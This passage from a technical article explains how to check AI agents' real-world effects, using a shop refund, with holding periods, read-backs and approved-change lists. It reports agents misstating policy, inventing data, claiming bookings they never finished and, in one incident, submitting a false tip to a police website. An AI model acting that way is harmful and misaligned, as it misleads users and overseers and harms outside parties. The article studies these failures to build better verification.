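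The shop can avoid this by writing the acceptable alternatives into the condition. It might allow either a $245 refund to the card or, if the bank returns that refund, a $245 transfer to an account the customer has confirmed. The condition should require exactly one of these, since a plain "or" would also be true if the customer received both. Each alternative needs its own matching ledger entry and email, or the agent could pass with a card refund and a message about a bank transfer. The condition should leave unspecified any values that don't matter, such as the time of the entry or the identifier the provider assigns.

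Too many required lines cause a different problem. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 everyday tasks set among realistic files and simulated applications. A run passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. In one task, the user wants a single restaurant that suits all her guests and asks which files settled the budget and timing. Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but 331 attempts failed only because the agent didn't name the required files. Those attempts received the same failing grade as a recommendation for a restaurant that was closed that evening.

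The user had asked for the files, so the criterion was fair, but she can't tell from a bare "fail" which of those problems she has. The shop should record the result of each line separately and limit the completion condition to problems somebody would have to fix. A stiff email can go into a quality review. If a refund fails its check because of a missing apology, employees will learn to ignore failed checks.

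### Filling in the values, and when they go out of date

Requests rarely contain every value that the condition needs. Zhang and colleagues work through an order with a phone that had already arrived and a phone case that had not shipped. The task was to cancel whatever could still be cancelled. Business rules supplied the rest, and all other data had to stay the same:

| Field | Before | Approved |
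|---|---|---|
| Status of the order | Partially delivered | Partially cancelled |
| Status of the phone case | Confirmed | Cancelled |
| Refund for the case | None | 35 |
| Refund method | None | Split, as in the original payment |

The refund amount came from the item's original price. When Zhang and colleagues changed it from 35 to 36, the comparison rejected the result, even though it included the requested cancellation. The instruction "cancel the order" would not have specified the amount or that the phone had to remain untouched.

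The same rule can produce a condition for any order, so a shop that handles hundreds of refunds a day doesn't have to write each one by hand. For order A-1042, a small program would take the $257 payment, subtract $12 for shipping and enter $245. If the policy also deducted a 10% restocking fee from the item's price, the condition would require $220.50, whatever the customer had asked for. If the rule is wrong, the checker will confirm a wrong amount, so the shop should test the rule on past returns with known correct refunds before relying on it.

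Filling in the values also exposes ambiguity. If the customer writes "please refund my last order" and has placed two on the same day, nobody can enter an order number without guessing. The shop should ask her which one she means before the agent starts. If the agent guesses, it may refund the wrong order and then accurately report that it refunded the order it chose. When only part of a request is unclear, the shop can approve a condition for the clear part and leave the rest as a separate task.

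A correct condition can become wrong between approval and action. In the invoice example, Zhang and colleagues suppose that the company blocklists the vendor after approving the payment. The amount and invoice number are unchanged, but the approval is no longer justified. EffectMatch therefore ties each approval to a single execution and to the state of the task when the approval was given. If that state changes in a relevant way, the agent needs a new approval.

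For the refund, the shop could list the facts its approval relied on: the warehouse has received the item, nobody has refunded it already, and the customer hasn't disputed the charge with her bank. The agent's software should check these again just before it sends the money. If the customer disputes the charge after that, the shop should treat the dispute as a new problem. It shouldn't rewrite the old condition to make a finished task look failed or a failed task look finished. Keeping each approved version with its date makes such edits visible.

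### Why the agent should not derive the condition from its own actions

Suppose the agent misreads the price as $254 and refunds that amount. If the condition comes from the agent's own call, it will require a $254 refund, the provider's data will show one, and the check will pass. The check can detect that the payment system lost the request, but not that the agent requested the wrong amount. Zhang and colleagues call this self-attestation, and to avoid it they have the application or the task owner set the target. The agent that tested its console chip against its own faulty model had the same problem.

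A language model could still draft the condition from the customer's request, the order record and the returns policy before the agent produces a plan. The draft could then be approved by an authorised person or under an authorised policy. The condition would no longer depend directly on the agent's actions, but if the same model also runs the agent, it may misread an unclear policy both times. For amounts and dates, an ordinary program is safer than a second reading by the same model.

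Reusing the result of an earlier successful run has a milder form of the same weakness. A test with saved results can show that the checker detects departures from a given target, but not that the target was right. Zhang and colleagues reused earlier results for 206 tasks, but for a set of twelve business tasks they calculated the approved result independently, using the request, the initial data and the business rules.

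### Whether the right end state is enough

An agent can reach the required state in an unacceptable way, for instance by misstating the shop's policy to the customer. Cao and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens by running GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. GPT-5 then judged every run on six points: whether the agent followed the policy in its actions, described the policy accurately, described the data accurately, did what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes, and answered the customer's questions.

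Depending on the model and domain, between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes broke at least one of these requirements. The share was about 27% for GPT-5 in both domains, about 56% in retail and 38% in airline for Kimi, and about 76% in retail and 78% in airline for Mistral. In retail, Mistral beat Kimi 68% to 61% by the benchmark's own measure, but Kimi led 27% to 16% when runs with violations no longer counted as successes.

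These figures aren't rates of serious harm, because one small misstatement disqualifies a run just as an unauthorised refund does. All three models also now have successors, and GPT-5 judged its own runs. Cao and colleagues checked the judge by reading all 131 successes it had flagged in the airline tasks, and they confirmed between 93.8% and 95.2% of them, depending on the model. That review supports the airline flags, but it didn't check for violations the judge missed.

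Many of these violations can be found by checking the agent's messages as well as the database. In the airline cases, false statements about policy or data made up about 35% of GPT-5's violations, 65% of Kimi's and 55% of Mistral's. For example, Mistral made arithmetic errors in refund amounts and invented flight details. A message to a customer is an effect, so the completion condition can include facts about it. The email line in the refund table already requires the right amount, and the shop could also require every statement about the returns policy to match the written policy.

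Other violations, such as a refund without the customer's prior confirmation, leave no trace in the final state. The condition then needs a line requiring the record of the run to show the customer's confirmation before the refund request. Another line could require the warehouse's receipt for the item to come before the refund request as well.

The shop should include a procedural rule in the completion condition only if breaking it would matter even when the refund is correct, as with rules on consent, authority and privacy. It can monitor the other rules separately. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs by the older model Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had received a perfect score on τ²-bench, and found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them (83%). But one common violation, writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, occurred in 128 of 140 Claude runs and needn't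 affect the result.

ShellBench is newer and much larger. Koc and colleagues ran twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, 53,100 times in total. The rubrics separate correctness criteria, which concern whether the work is right, from safety criteria, which concern whether the agent avoided harmful or prohibited steps. In one task, the agent needs a private calendar entry to choose a suitable clinic appointment but must not reveal that entry in its reply. An agent that chooses the right time can still fail by revealing the entry.

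Of the 26,151 runs that met every correctness criterion, 2,589 (9.9%) failed a safety criterion. The share ranged from 6.5% for GPT-6 Astra to 20.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Among all runs, including those with incorrect work, 15.7% failed a safety criterion. In a task about freight charges, 214 of 531 submissions recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. A limit on counts and a required value would catch this kind of mistake.

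Some of ShellBench's safety failures are omissions. The most frequently failed safety criterion among the tasks chosen for public release requires a plan to keep a child's school pickup covered, and 79.5% of submissions failed it. An answer that never mentions the pickup also fails. Koc and colleagues judge that the same is true of six of the ten most-failed safety criteria in that group. The judge model, GPT-6.1 Sol, also made errors. In a sample, human annotators confirmed only 10 of its 17 safety failures and disagreed with 3 of its 84 safety passes. The 9.9% is reasonable evidence that correct work and acceptable conduct do not always go together in current agents, but it is not a precise rate of harm.

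Agents seem to avoid actions that are plainly off limits. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), agents had access to both a safe tool and a forbidden, potentially destructive one in 8,496 runs, and used the forbidden tool in only 75 of them (0.9%). Comparing this result with ShellBench's suggests that agents more often get the details of a permitted action wrong than take a forbidden one, but the two benchmarks differ too much to be sure. Blocking dangerous tools would not prevent most of the shop's possible refund errors, because the agent needs the refund tool and can use it to send the wrong amount.

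An agent can also cause an effect that no one planned to check for. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a form on a Philadelphia police website. Its task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*. The model wrote as someone who remembered seeing a person matching the description near the scene. The tip ended up in spam and never reached investigators.

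The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's account of the agent's instructions, which prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but "did not rule out form submissions". This list of forbidden actions implicitly allowed everything its writers had not thought of. A list of approved changes would instead have prohibited any change it did not include. For a test that needed no outside effects, that list would have been empty, and submitting any form would have violated it.

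Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days after the agent sent it, and told the police on October 7. According to the police, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), the company then ended the testing process and added a validation mechanism for future tests. The delay suggests that nobody was routinely checking which forms the agent had submitted. An empty list of approved changes would have made the tip a violation from the day it was sent, but Anthropic would have needed a record of the agent's outgoing requests to detect it.

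## Deciding how long the result must last

The completion condition for the $245 refund describes a state that can end. The provider may show the refund as succeeded on Monday and as failed two weeks later. Whether the task counts as complete depends on the holding period, which is how long the refund must remain succeeded. Like the rest of the condition, this period has to be set before the agent starts. Otherwise, somebody could pick one that ends just before the refund fails.

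### What "durable" can mean

To a database engineer, a change is durable if it survives a crash. A database typically writes the change to disk before it reports success, so it can recover the change after a power failure. Similarly, under SMTP, the protocol that carries mail between servers, a server that answers "250 OK" to a message takes responsibility for delivering it or passing it on, and must not lose it just because the machine later crashes (Klensin, 2008). Durable storage protects whatever value it holds, right or wrong, so a refund of $24.50 would survive a crash just as well as one of $245.

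Banks and accountants care more about finality, meaning the institution's own rules no longer allow a reversal. A status name is a poor guide to finality. Stripe's *The Refund object* lists five statuses: pending, requires_action, succeeded, failed and canceled. For payment methods without built-in refunds, such as bank transfers, Stripe uses "succeeded" when it expects the money to arrive. If the customer's bank sends the money back, the status returns to "requires_action" and Stripe asks the customer for corrected bank details. Yuno passes refunds on to providers such as Stripe, but its *Unreferenced Refund Status* calls "succeeded" terminal and describes the money as delivered. That page covers refunds that aren't tied to an earlier payment, so it doesn't strictly contradict Stripe's, but a shop that relied on the word "terminal" could stop checking too early.

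A result can also be durable in the sense that it stays true after other people and programs have acted. A closed order is never final, because any employee with access can reopen it, so the shop can only require that it stay closed for long enough.

### How a correct result is lost

A refund can fail after the provider accepts it, through no fault of the agent. The customer may have cancelled her card or reported it stolen, or she may dispute the charge while the refund is pending. An employee may cancel the refund in Stripe's dashboard. With bank debits, the shop also risks paying twice, because the customer's bank can return the money through a dispute while the shop is refunding it. The provider would then show exactly one refund, as the condition requires, but the customer would have two credits. A shop that accepts bank debits therefore needs a condition that also covers disputes.

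Email can fail days after the agent sends it. If the receiving server is unreachable, the sending server queues the message and tries again. Klensin suggests two attempts in the first hour and then one every two or three hours, and says the sender generally shouldn't give up for at least 4 to 5 days. The server sends a bounce, the notice of failed delivery, only after it gives up. The bounce goes to the return address on the message's envelope, so the shop won't find out if nobody reads that mailbox. The absence of a bounce doesn't prove delivery either. Klensin calls it "extremely dangerous" for a server to drop mail silently, but accepts that servers do so in practice to deal with junk mail. Waiting longer can't reveal a silently dropped message, because the server sends no notice.

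Other programs can restore old values after the agent changes them. Suppose the shop's warehouse software exports all orders at 6 p.m. and a synchronisation job writes them back to the order record at 2 a.m. If the agent closes order A-1042 at 6:05 p.m., the export still lists it as open. A check at 7 p.m. shows the order closed, but the job reopens it at 2 a.m., even though neither program has malfunctioned in any obvious way.

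Software changes are lost in much the same way. Suppose the shop asks an agent to correct the refund amount in its email template, and the agent deploys a new version that works. The next day an engineer rolls back the deployment because of an unrelated fault, and the wrong amount returns. Restoring a database from last night's backup can also delete a ledger entry the agent posted this morning.

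### Why no record can show that a result lasts for ever

It is tempting to require that the refund become correct at some point and stay correct for ever after. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, call this a *persistence* property. They classify requirements on a system by when something must be true, treating the system's behaviour as an endless sequence of states. If *C* is the completion condition, four of their classes look like this:

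| Class | Requirement | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | *C* is always true | □*C* |
| Guarantee | *C* is true at least once | ◇*C* |
| Recurrence | *C* is true infinitely many times | □◇*C* |
| Persistence | *C* is true continuously from some point on | ◇□*C* |

The square means "at every moment from now on" and the diamond means "at some moment, now or later".

A checker can examine only a finite record of what has happened so far, not an endless sequence. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) therefore uses three truth values. A requirement is *true* on a finite record if every possible continuation would satisfy it, *false* if no continuation would, and *inconclusive* otherwise.

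A single reading that shows *C* to be true is enough to confirm "*C* is true at least once" permanently. No finite record can refute that claim, because *C* might still become true later. The claim "*C* is always true" can be refuted by one reading that shows *C* to be false, but no number of good readings can confirm it.

No finite record can show whether persistence holds. Suppose *C* has been true for 30 days. It may stay true for ever, as the requirement demands, or it may fail once a month for ever. A bad reading on day 31 wouldn't settle the question, since the shop could repair the refund and the repair could last. Bauer and colleagues illustrate this problem with recurrence, and call a record *ugly* if no continuation of it can produce a true or false result. The same holds for persistence because, as Manna and Pnueli show, the two are complements. "Eventually always *C*" fails exactly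 when *C* is false infinitely often, so a record that settled one question would settle the other.

Persistence also seems to be rare among the requirements engineers write down. The documentation of Spot, a set of tools for temporal logic, sorts 55 common requirement patterns into these classes. Of these, 37 are safety patterns and only one is a persistence pattern.

### A deadline and a holding period

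The shop can replace "eventually" with a deadline *T* and "for ever" with a holding period *W*. The task is complete if

there is a time *t* ≤ *T* such that *C* is true at every moment from *t* to *t* + *W*.

The check needs both a deadline and a holding period. An agent that never issues the refund would never fail if there were no deadline, and a refund that fails an hour later would still count as complete without a holding period.

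By *T* + *W* at the latest, a complete record is enough to decide whether the task met this requirement. Suppose *T* is day 10 and *W* is 30 days. The card refund succeeds on day 2, but the bank sends the money back on day 6. The shop pays by bank transfer instead, as the condition allows, and by day 9 the transfer, the ledger entry and the email are all correct. The 30 days restart on day 9, so the task is complete on day 39 if nothing else goes wrong. If *C* had still been false on day 10, the task would have failed then. The verdict is undetermined until the task either completes or fails.

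Some changes shouldn't count as failures. If the customer changes her mind on day 3 and asks for the item back, an employee will rightly reopen the order. Manna and Pnueli's operator "*p* unless *q*" allows for this by requiring *p* to stay true forever or until *q* happens. The shop can require the order to stay closed for the holding period unless the customer asks for a change and an authorised employee approves it. The shop should name these exceptions in advance, or people will be able to excuse any reversal afterwards.

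### Choosing the times for each system

The deadline has to allow for *visibility lag*, the delay between a change being stored and a query showing it. Li's simulated mail service has a 120-second lag, so a checker that looked for emails by search would fail every one of them under a one-minute deadline. *T* should be at least the longest normal processing time plus the longest visibility lag, but no longer than the customer can reasonably wait.

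Lag also matters at the end of the holding period. If query results can be out of date by up to *L*, a reading may show the state as it was *L* earlier, so the checker should take its last reading no earlier than *t* + *W* + *L*.

To choose *W*, the shop can list everything that could undo the result and note when each would show up. For the nightly job, *W* has to cover a full export and import that both begin after the agent's change. If the agent closes the order just after 6 p.m. on Monday, the next export is at 6 p.m. on Tuesday and its import runs at 2 a.m. on Wednesday, 32 hours after the change.

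The shop might arrive at these values, which are illustrative except for the provider's 30 days and the mail server's 4 to 5:

| System | *T* | *W* | Reason for *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order record | 5 minutes | 2 days | Covers a full cycle of the nightly job |
| Payment provider | 3 days | 35 days | A failed refund can take up to 30 days to come back |
| Accounting ledger | 1 hour | Until the accountant closes the month | Employees can edit entries while the month is open |
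| Customer email | 10 minutes | 6 days | The mail server may retry for 4 to 5 days before it sends a bounce |

The provider's extra five days are a margin, because Stripe counts the 30 days from the refund's posting date in one passage and from the request in another. The email row also needs checking against the shop's own mail server, because a server should keep trying to deliver a message for at least 4 to 5 days and may be set to try for longer.

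Limits on counts need a holding period, just as amounts do. A refund request that the agent gave up on may still go through later and create a second refund, so "exactly one refund" can be true at noon but no longer hold by one o'clock.

When each line has its own period, a fact can stop being true after its period ends but before the final verdict. For example, the order may stay closed for its two days and then reopen on day 12, during the refund's 35-day period. Every line passes, even though the four facts were not all true when the shop declared the task complete. The shop can catch this by reading every line once more before the final verdict.

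### What a longer wait buys

Thirty-five days is a long time to leave a refund open. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how many reversals the shop would find and how much each day costs.

In an illustrative set of 1,000 refunds, all look correct at first, but twelve are later reversed: nine within a day, two more within the week, and one after that.

| Time of check | Reversals found | Reversals missed | "Complete" verdicts later overtaken by a reversal | Delay to the verdict |
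|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0 | 12 | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) | None |
| After one day | 9 | 3 | 3 of 991 (0.3%) | 1 day |
| After one week | 11 | 1 | 1 of 989 (0.1%) | 7 days |

The first day of waiting finds the most reversals for the delay it causes. It finds nine and delays the verdict on 988 sound refunds by one day each, which is about 110 days of delay per reversal. The next six days find two more and add 5,928 days of delay, or 2,964 days per reversal, about 27 times as much as on the first day.

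If each day of delay costs the shop one cent, a reversal costs about $1.10 to find on the first day and $29.64 during the rest of the week. If a missed reversal costs the shop $20 in complaints and staff time, the shop should stop looking after a day. If it costs $50, looking for the full week is worth the expense. Late discovery can cost much more when other work builds on the result, for example when an accountant files the month's figures before a refund fails.

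How much a delay matters depends on what has to wait for the verdict. The shop can email the customer before then, as long as it says only that it has sent the money, not that the money has arrived. If nothing else has to wait and a program monitors the result, an extra day matters very little, so the shop may as well use the full 35 days.

If a refund is reversed on day 3, a one-day check that passed it still applied its condition correctly, because the condition required the refund to last only one day. The choice of *W* therefore depends on what the shop owes the customer as well as on cost. The shop may be willing to miss one reversal in 1,000 for $245 refunds but not for $24,500 ones.

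The shop needs its own history to fill in such a table, since Stripe's 30 days is a maximum and doesn't show when most failures occur. It should use only refunds more than 35 days old, because newer ones may still fail. Estimating the rate of rare events also takes a lot of data. If 1 refund in 1,000 is reversed late, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 per 1,000.

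### What happens between two readings

The definition requires *C* to be true throughout the holding period, but a checker that queries the provider once on Monday and once on Friday tests *C* only at those two moments. For example, under Stripe's listed statuses, a refund by bank transfer could be "succeeded" on Monday, then go back to "requires_action" on Tuesday when the bank returns the money because of a typing error in the account number. If the customer corrects the number and the refund is "succeeded" again by Friday, both checks pass even though the money had come back in between.

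Missing a change between readings sometimes doesn't matter, because the customer still gets her money, but it does if another program acted in the meantime. If the nightly job reopens the order and an employee closes it again before the next reading, the warehouse may have shipped a second item while the order was open. More frequent readings shorten the gap but can't eliminate it.

Some systems give each record a version number and raise it with every write, so a checker can tell whether the record changed between two checks. If order A-1042 is closed at version 7 on Monday and still at version 7 on Friday, nobody wrote to it in between, so it stayed closed. This works only if every write raises the number and no number is reused. Restoring from a backup can break these conditions. If the order is at version 9 on Friday, there were two writes, and the checker has to find out what they changed.

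A checker can answer that question from an event log, which lists the changes in order. Stripe sends an event whenever a refund is created or changed, and a program can store these events to rebuild the refund's history. Stripe recommends listening at least for the event that marks a refund's creation, but a shop that did only this would miss failures, for which Stripe sends a separate event. An update doesn't necessarily mean there is a problem, since Stripe also sends one when it adds the reference number for tracing a refund. The shop's program may also miss an event while it is down, so the checker should still query the refund at the end of the holding period. If the final reading doesn't match the stored history, the log is incomplete.

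### Tasks that end and duties that continue

A task such as "Refund this customer" ends when its holding period does, but no holding period can complete a duty such as "Keep the ledger in agreement with the payment provider," because there will be new refunds next month. Manna and Pnueli similarly distinguish programs that produce a final result from *reactive* systems, such as operating systems, whose main role is to keep interacting with their surroundings.

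A duty still needs a condition that a checker can test, such as "every refund gets a ledger entry within one day", which a single late entry violates. "Every refund eventually gets a ledger entry" is too loose, because an entry still missing after a year could arrive later. No record can prove that the shop will always meet the one-day standard, so an agent can truthfully report only that the shop has met it so far. The shop can also divide the duty into tasks that end, such as confirming that every refund made in May had a matching entry within a day.

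A person or program has to keep checking the result, and detecting a problem doesn't fix it. Bauer and colleagues limit runtime verification to detection and leave the response to other software. One common response is a repair program that regularly compares the actual state with the required one and corrects any difference. This suits the status of an order but is risky for payments. If the provider's data lags and doesn't yet show a refund, the repair program may send another $245.

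Repair programs can also work against each other. If one closes order A-1042 every morning and the synchronisation job reopens it every night, anyone who checks during the day will find it closed. The shop should therefore count repairs, because a record that needs the same correction every day has an underlying problem that the repair program isn't fixing.

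## Checking the state of each system

Whether the shop checks the refund once or over 35 days, each check compares what the four systems store with the completion condition. The *checker*, which can be a program, a model or a person, has to read the systems of record themselves. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed to see a page of reservation details without taking the snapshot it needed to see the page. The agent then created two real calendar events from those details, with the status "confirmed", and told the user that the booking was complete. A checker that read only the calendar would have found both flights there, even though the agent had never finished booking them.

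### Reading the refund back

A *read-back* is a new query of a system after an action to see what it now stores. The checker starts from the identifiers in the completion condition, payment P-3307 and order A-1042. It can use the refund identifier in the agent's report to find that refund, but it also has to request every refund on P-3307 from the provider, because a query for one refund won't show whether the payment has others.

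The checker should query the system with its own credentials, over a connection the agent can't change. Suppose a wrong setting points the agent's refund tool at the provider's test system, where no real money moves. The refund will succeed there, and a read-back through the same tool will find it. A checker with its own connection to the live system will find no refund.

Those credentials should only allow reading. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* makes every check read-only so a program can safely repeat it. The checker may need to repeat a query several times because a new refund may not show up until the visibility lag has passed. The paper's checks can therefore return "unknown" as well as "true" and "false".

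Once the data is up to date, the checker compares every value and count with the condition. It looks for required changes that are missing, such as the ledger entry, and for unwanted changes, such as a second email. Finding these unwanted changes requires either a copy of the protected records from before the run or a log of everything written since.

Finally, the checker saves what it read, along with the time, the system and the record's version. For the order, it might save "A-1042, closed as returned, version 7, read from the live order database at 14:05:10 UTC on March 9". If the order is open a week later, the shop can tell whether somebody reopened it after that reading or the checker read the wrong database.

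In *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), checking the result raised the score for correct claims in agents' final reports by 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.38) across 144 matched pairs of runs. The gain was 0.52 in the 27 pairs where only part of an effect had happened and the system's reply overstated it. One GPT model gained nothing because it already reported cautiously enough to avoid these false claims.

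### What each kind of evidence can establish

A read-back is only one kind of evidence. The table applies seven kinds to the refund.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | The provider accepted the refund request | The refund succeeded, or nothing else changed |
| Read-back | P-3307 has one $245 refund at the time of the query | Who created it, or what changed in records that nobody queried |
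| Before-and-after comparison | Every net difference in the records it covers | Changes that somebody reversed in between, or who made a change |
| Event log | Which changes happened and in what order | Changes outside the log, or missing from it |
| Confirmation from an outside party | A fact the shop can't query, such as money reaching the customer's account | The state of the order and the ledger |
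| Screen image | What a page displayed at one moment | Values that the page hides, rounds or has not yet saved |
| Human inspection | Matters of judgement, such as whether the email is clear | Consistent answers for thousands of refunds |

Other signals, such as a *heartbeat*, show even less than an acknowledgement. A heartbeat is a regular message from the program that runs an agent, and Hong (2026) points out in *AZOWL AgentOps Task-Scoped Governance for Deployed Agent Applications* that it shows only that the program reported recently.

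A read-back can match the condition without showing that the agent caused the match. Zhang and colleagues tested read-backs on issues in GitHub, a code-hosting service. After each change, their program fetched the issue again and compared five fields, including the title and the assigned people, with the intended values. All 40 normal runs matched. In 40 other runs, someone else changed the title, and the program detected the mismatch every time. But the program couldn't attribute either result to the agent's own request.

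Screen images are weak evidence because different data can look the same on a screen. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a spreadsheet cell that displays a total, which looks the same whether the cell contains a formula or a typed number. If the task was to add a formula, no model can tell from that image alone whether the task succeeded. A program that opens the file can read the formula directly. When the task concerns appearance, such as the layout of a poster, the image is the right evidence and the stored data may be of little use.

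Zhang and colleagues compared several levels of evidence on the same faults, with 20 runs for each. In one fault, a database update also produced a hidden extra write. A workflow with careful requests, read-back and retry controls accepted the result in all 20 runs. With the database's ordinary audit records added, the workflow rejected it in all 20. In another fault, a remote service made an unapproved extra change. The read-back workflow did not detect the change and continued, while the audit records left the result uncertain and stopped the next step. A complete record of the service's changes revealed the mismatch, but only after the change had happened.

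### Four readings at different moments

The completion condition requires all four systems to be right at the same time, but a checker reads them one after another. Suppose the ledger is slow to post its entry, and an employee reopens the order in the meantime:

| Time | Event | Order | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | The checker reads the order: closed, version 7 | Closed | No entry |
| 12:01 | An employee reopens the order | Open | No entry |
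| 12:02 | The ledger posts the entry | Open | One entry |
| 12:03 | The checker reads the ledger: one entry | Open | One entry |

The checker has now recorded a closed order and one ledger entry. Each reading was accurate when it was taken, but the two were never true at the same time, because the order had reopened before the entry appeared.

A single database can prevent a check from mixing data from different times. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) describes a query split among parallel workers, where one worker reads its part of the data before some changes and another reads its part after them. Google's Spanner database avoids this inconsistency by keeping multiple versions of the data and having every worker read as of the same point in time. The shop can't get data as of 12:00 from its own database, a payment company and a mail service unless all three support reading data as of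 a chosen time.

The systems also have to be consistent with each other, not just individually. *S-Bus* (2026) presents software that coordinates agents' access to shared data and guarantees that their reads are fresh. That guarantee may not hold across two installations, because neither one's log contains the reads that cross between them. Chandy and Lamport's algorithm, which *Complete CALM* (2026) discusses, records a consistent state of several communicating systems without stopping them. In such a state, no change appears without the changes that caused it. But the systems have to take part in the algorithm, and a shop can't add it to its payment provider's system.

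The shop can still establish a common moment by reading every system twice. The checker reads all four, waits for every reply, and then reads all four again. If every version number is the same in both rounds, all four values from the first round were true together at some moment between the rounds.

To see why, let *a*ᵢ be the time when the checker receives its first reply from system *i*, and *b*ᵢ the time when it sends that system its second query. An unchanged version number means that the record did not change between *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ. Because the checker waits for every first reply before it sends any second query, there is a moment *m* with

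max *a*ᵢ < *m* < min *b*ᵢ.

This moment lies between *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ for every system, so all four held the recorded values at *m*. The four systems' clocks don't have to agree, because the argument relies only on the sequence of the checker's own actions. In the example above, the checker would find the order at version 8 in the second round, so it would reject the combination and start again.

The method relies on four assumptions:

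- Every write raises the version number, and the system never reuses a number. *Global Coherence* (2026) relies on a similar assumption when it uses version numbers to detect that an agent's information has gone out of date.
- Each reply takes the value and its version number from the same moment.
- The version covers everything the line of the condition is about. A second refund on P-3307 needn't change the version of the existing refund, so the checker needs a version for the payment's whole list of refunds.
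- Replies are current, or the shop knows how far behind they can be. If a reply can be out of date by up to *L*, the checker has to wait at least *L* after the last first-round reply before it starts the second round.

Some systems have no version numbers. If a ledger only adds entries and never edits or deletes them, its entry count can serve as a version, because an unchanged count means nothing was added. A complete event log can serve the same purpose.

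The second round adds only four queries, and it will usually match the first because a refund's records don't change often. If a record changes every few seconds, the two rounds might never match, and the checker can't confirm that everything it read was true at the same moment. Even after a match, an employee could reopen the order a second later. *Context Lake* (2026) therefore requires systems to limit the time between reading data and acting on it. The shop could likewise read everything again before telling the customer that her refund is complete if more than, say, a minute has passed since the last reading.

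### How EffectMatch checks changes before they become permanent

All of these readings happen after the agent has acted. When the shop controls the database, it can check a change before making it permanent. EffectMatch, the program that compares observed changes with an approved list, does this where it can. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the steps with invoice 4711, whose update also triggers an unapproved notification:

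1. The application approves one change, from "pending" to "paid", for one execution. EffectMatch marks the approval as used before the agent's command runs, so a program that restarts after a crash can't run the command again under the old approval.
2. EffectMatch checks its *observation boundary*, the declared set of objects and channels in which it can detect changes. Here the boundary includes the invoice table, the notification table and the trigger that connects them. Every route by which the agent's database account could cause a lasting change must be either under observation or blocked. If EffectMatch finds a route that is neither, it refuses to run the command.
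3. The command runs inside a database transaction that EffectMatch holds open. The update sets off the hidden trigger. Both writes appear in a log, and both are still reversible.
4. EffectMatch compares the log with the approval and finds two changes instead of one. It rolls back both, so the invoice is still pending and the notification table is still empty, even though the command returned success.
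5. EffectMatch saves the rejection. Any program that depends on the payment has to read this record before it starts, and stops when it finds the rejection.

Reading back the invoice during step 3 would have shown "paid", as approved, but missed the notification, which is in a table that doesn't appear in the approval. The boundary therefore has to include everything the command could change, whether or not it appears in the task. In the tests on PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the boundary covered 11 to 13 tables, depending on the task.

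The comparison has three possible outcomes. Let *A* be the approved collection of changes and *E* the observed one:

| Outcome | Is the record of changes known to be complete? | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| EXACT | Yes | *E* = *A* |
| DIVERGED | Yes | *E* ≠ *A* |
| INDETERMINATE | No | None possible |

A record may contain the expected number of changes and still be missing another one. Only EXACT allows later work to continue. Under these definitions, an incomplete record that already shows two refunds to the customer is INDETERMINATE, although the shop would know something had gone wrong. A shop using this scheme should act on the second refund without waiting for the rest of the record.

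How much EffectMatch can prevent depends on the *backend*, the system that carries out and stores the change. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three classes:

| Class | What EffectMatch can do | Where it might apply in the refund |
|---|---|---|
| PROMOTABLE | Hold the change, inspect it, then either make it permanent or discard it | The shop's own order database and ledger |
| MEDIATED | Build the request itself from the approval, send it through a gateway that the agent can't bypass, and read the result back | The payment provider, if it recognises repeated requests and only the gateway has the credentials |
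| OPAQUE | Restrict the requests that pass through it and examine whatever evidence is available afterwards | A mail service that the shop can't control this closely |

With a MEDIATED backend, the agent can't change the amount from $245 to $254 because it doesn't write the request, but the provider could still add an effect that nobody approved. When EffectMatch finds a mismatch on a MEDIATED or OPAQUE backend, it can only stop later steps and can't take back the money or the email.

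### What the experiments found

The main experiments used STATE-Bench, a public set of shopping, customer-support and travel tasks that run on simulated business data. Zhang and colleagues took the 12 tasks with independently calculated results and the 206 with saved results, and introduced faults such as leaving out a write or altering an amount.

They compared EffectMatch with two simpler methods. Direct execution saves whatever the tools produce. Error-triggered rollback discards the work if any tool reports an error. The table shows how many wrong results each method saved, out of all the runs with that fault:

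| Tasks | Fault | Direct execution | Error-triggered rollback | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, specified independently | Missing write | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| 12, specified independently | Repeated write | 9 of 36 | 9 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| 12, specified independently | Altered value | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| 12, specified independently | Extra field changed | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
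| 206, saved references | Missing write | 354 of 618 | 138 of 618 | 0 of 618 |
| 206, saved references | Repeated write | 138 of 618 | 138 of 618 | 0 of 618 |

Some counts are below the number of runs because the fault did no harm.

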